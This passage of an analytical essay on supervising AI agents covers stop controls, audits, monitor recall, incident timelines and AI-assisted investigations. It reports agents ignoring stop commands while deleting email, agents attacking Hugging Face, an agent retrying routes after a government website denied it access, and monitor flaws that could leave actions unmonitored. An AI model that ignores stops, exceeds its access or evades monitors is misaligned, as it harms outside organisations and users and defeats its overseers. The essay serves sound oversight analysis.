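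The pause is an observer's emergency stop, and it was practical because only a limited group was using the model. A stop button may be less dependable for an individual user. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the process by hand. A stop control should act on the program that runs the agent, so that it works however the agent responds to a stop command.

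Anthropic tested what people add to a pre-release audit, using three models that engaged in sabotage and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated one told the two groups apart, while the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The sample was very small, and these models made no attempt to hide, but the test supports giving an experienced person enough time to investigate a few important cases.

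In a larger simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company takes this as evidence that Astra is better behaved, which is plausible. But fewer flags could also mean that the monitor misses more of the newer model's misbehaviour, so the comparison needs a measure of the monitor's recall for each model.

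Outside testing can find such gaps. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public received only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

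### When people found out

In two of the 2026 incidents, people learned what agents had done only afterward. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the Hugging Face attack. The dates for Anthropic's incidents come from a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests |
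|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 11–13 July | From April |
| Someone noticed | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July | Nobody did for about three months |
| The developer connected it to its own agents | 20 July | After it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July |
| Someone acted | OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July | Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July |

OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but the discovery that the agents were probably responsible came a week after the attack ended. By then, the victim had already announced the attack. In the terms used for reviewers, OpenAI was an observer whose records could explain the harm but didn't lead anyone to stop it.

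Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own. In a letter, Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a critic's reading, but a delay of three months supports it. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. The people running the tests may therefore have believed that the models could not reach a real system. Monitors need to check such assumptions too, for instance by raising an alert whenever a supposedly isolated agent reaches an outside address.

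Anthropic said its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this serious, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned changes to containment and monitoring, wrote new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work.

In the Medicare incident, an OpenAI agent had to summarise public data on medical spending from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The Indian Express reports that when the website denied access by one route, the agent tried another. Since 23 September, OpenAI has disclosed this and other cases of unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. It has informed more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity and is still reviewing its data to determine the extent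 of the access.

Arora thinks a monitor should treat a denial followed by a second attempt as a warning sign. This is a good rule, but it needs limits because agents are also refused for harmless reasons, such as a mistyped file name. If 1% of the invented company's daily actions were refused and each refusal went to a reviewer, that would add 1,000 alerts a day. The company could instead pause the agent only when an outside organisation has refused it access, which would probably cover far fewer cases.

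### Investigating afterwards with AI

Investigating an incident can require far more reading than the original review would have. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. If each transcript had only a million tokens, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

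METR's small team had AI agents do most of the reading. The team had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, and then to 400 million. It spent roughly $400,000 on the models. OpenAI's current review of its own logs reportedly costs over $500,000 a day.

METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors nobody had caught, and that it could not rule out deliberate deception by them. The report's conclusions could still be correct, but its reliability depends on which claims people checked against the original transcripts.

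*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI investigators on a related case, in which another group of OpenAI agents left messages on an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had already published a report on the case. Twelve models got the wiki's logs and up to two hours to write their own accounts, which another model then scored. Coverage of the human report's 38 main findings made up 70% of the score, and how well the account's summary conveyed the overall story made up the other 30%.

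The best model averaged 51.5%, and scores usually rose with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% after ten minutes, 38.8% after thirty and 48.6% after two hours. An AI investigator can therefore produce a useful first draft within two hours, but a reader who relied on it alone would probably miss much of what people had found.

The scores may be too low because the models had at most 3,000 words and the human report was several times longer. GPT-6 Astra covered 6 percentage points more of the findings when the researchers asked for a longer report. But the test was easier than a real investigation, because the models received a fixed set of logs and didn't have to notice that records were missing or decide what to request next. The scores also measured only how much of the human report a model recovered and didn't count the false claims it added.

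OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. The researchers then changed the names and addresses in the logs so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still seldom suggested that an AI company was the source, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias toward one company. A general reluctance to accuse any developer fits these results better than a cover-up, but either tendency would lead an investigator to leave out something important. It makes sense to have models from two developers investigate separately, and then have a person examine every disagreement and check the most serious claims in the original logs.

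### Exceptions or limits?

One way to supervise agents is to have AI monitors read every session and send people only the exceptions. The strongest reason is volume. At 70% utilisation, the company's 17 reviewers have about 71 hours a day for reading. If a person had to spend an hour reading each session, the company could run only about 71 sessions a day instead of 1,000. Monitors are also better than people at some routine checks, as Anthropic's permission study showed, and they don't get tired.

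The other way is to let agents do only what people can supervise. Arora points out that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and many organisations never write down what an agent may and may not do. Monitors also do worse on long, many-step tasks, the work companies most want agents to do. If an agent's internet access is blocked and the block works, the agent stays offline even when the monitor misses an attempt to connect. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that people also have to check that such limits work.

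As with the timing of review, the choice depends mainly on whether the company can still undo the damage when a person hears of it. If agents only edit unreleased code, requiring people to read everything would give up over 90% of the agents' work for little benefit. If an agent can enter other organisations' systems, even half an hour's delay is too long, and a better monitor helps only if it can stop the action without waiting for a person.

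The two approaches also interact, because more agents produce more exceptions. With a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 sessions a day require 12 reviewers for the false alarms alone, and 2,000 sessions require 24. A manager who doubles the agents' work without hiring more reviewers reduces the supervision of every session, even if the monitor and the rules stay the same. Whoever approves more agents should therefore also have to show who will read the additional alerts.
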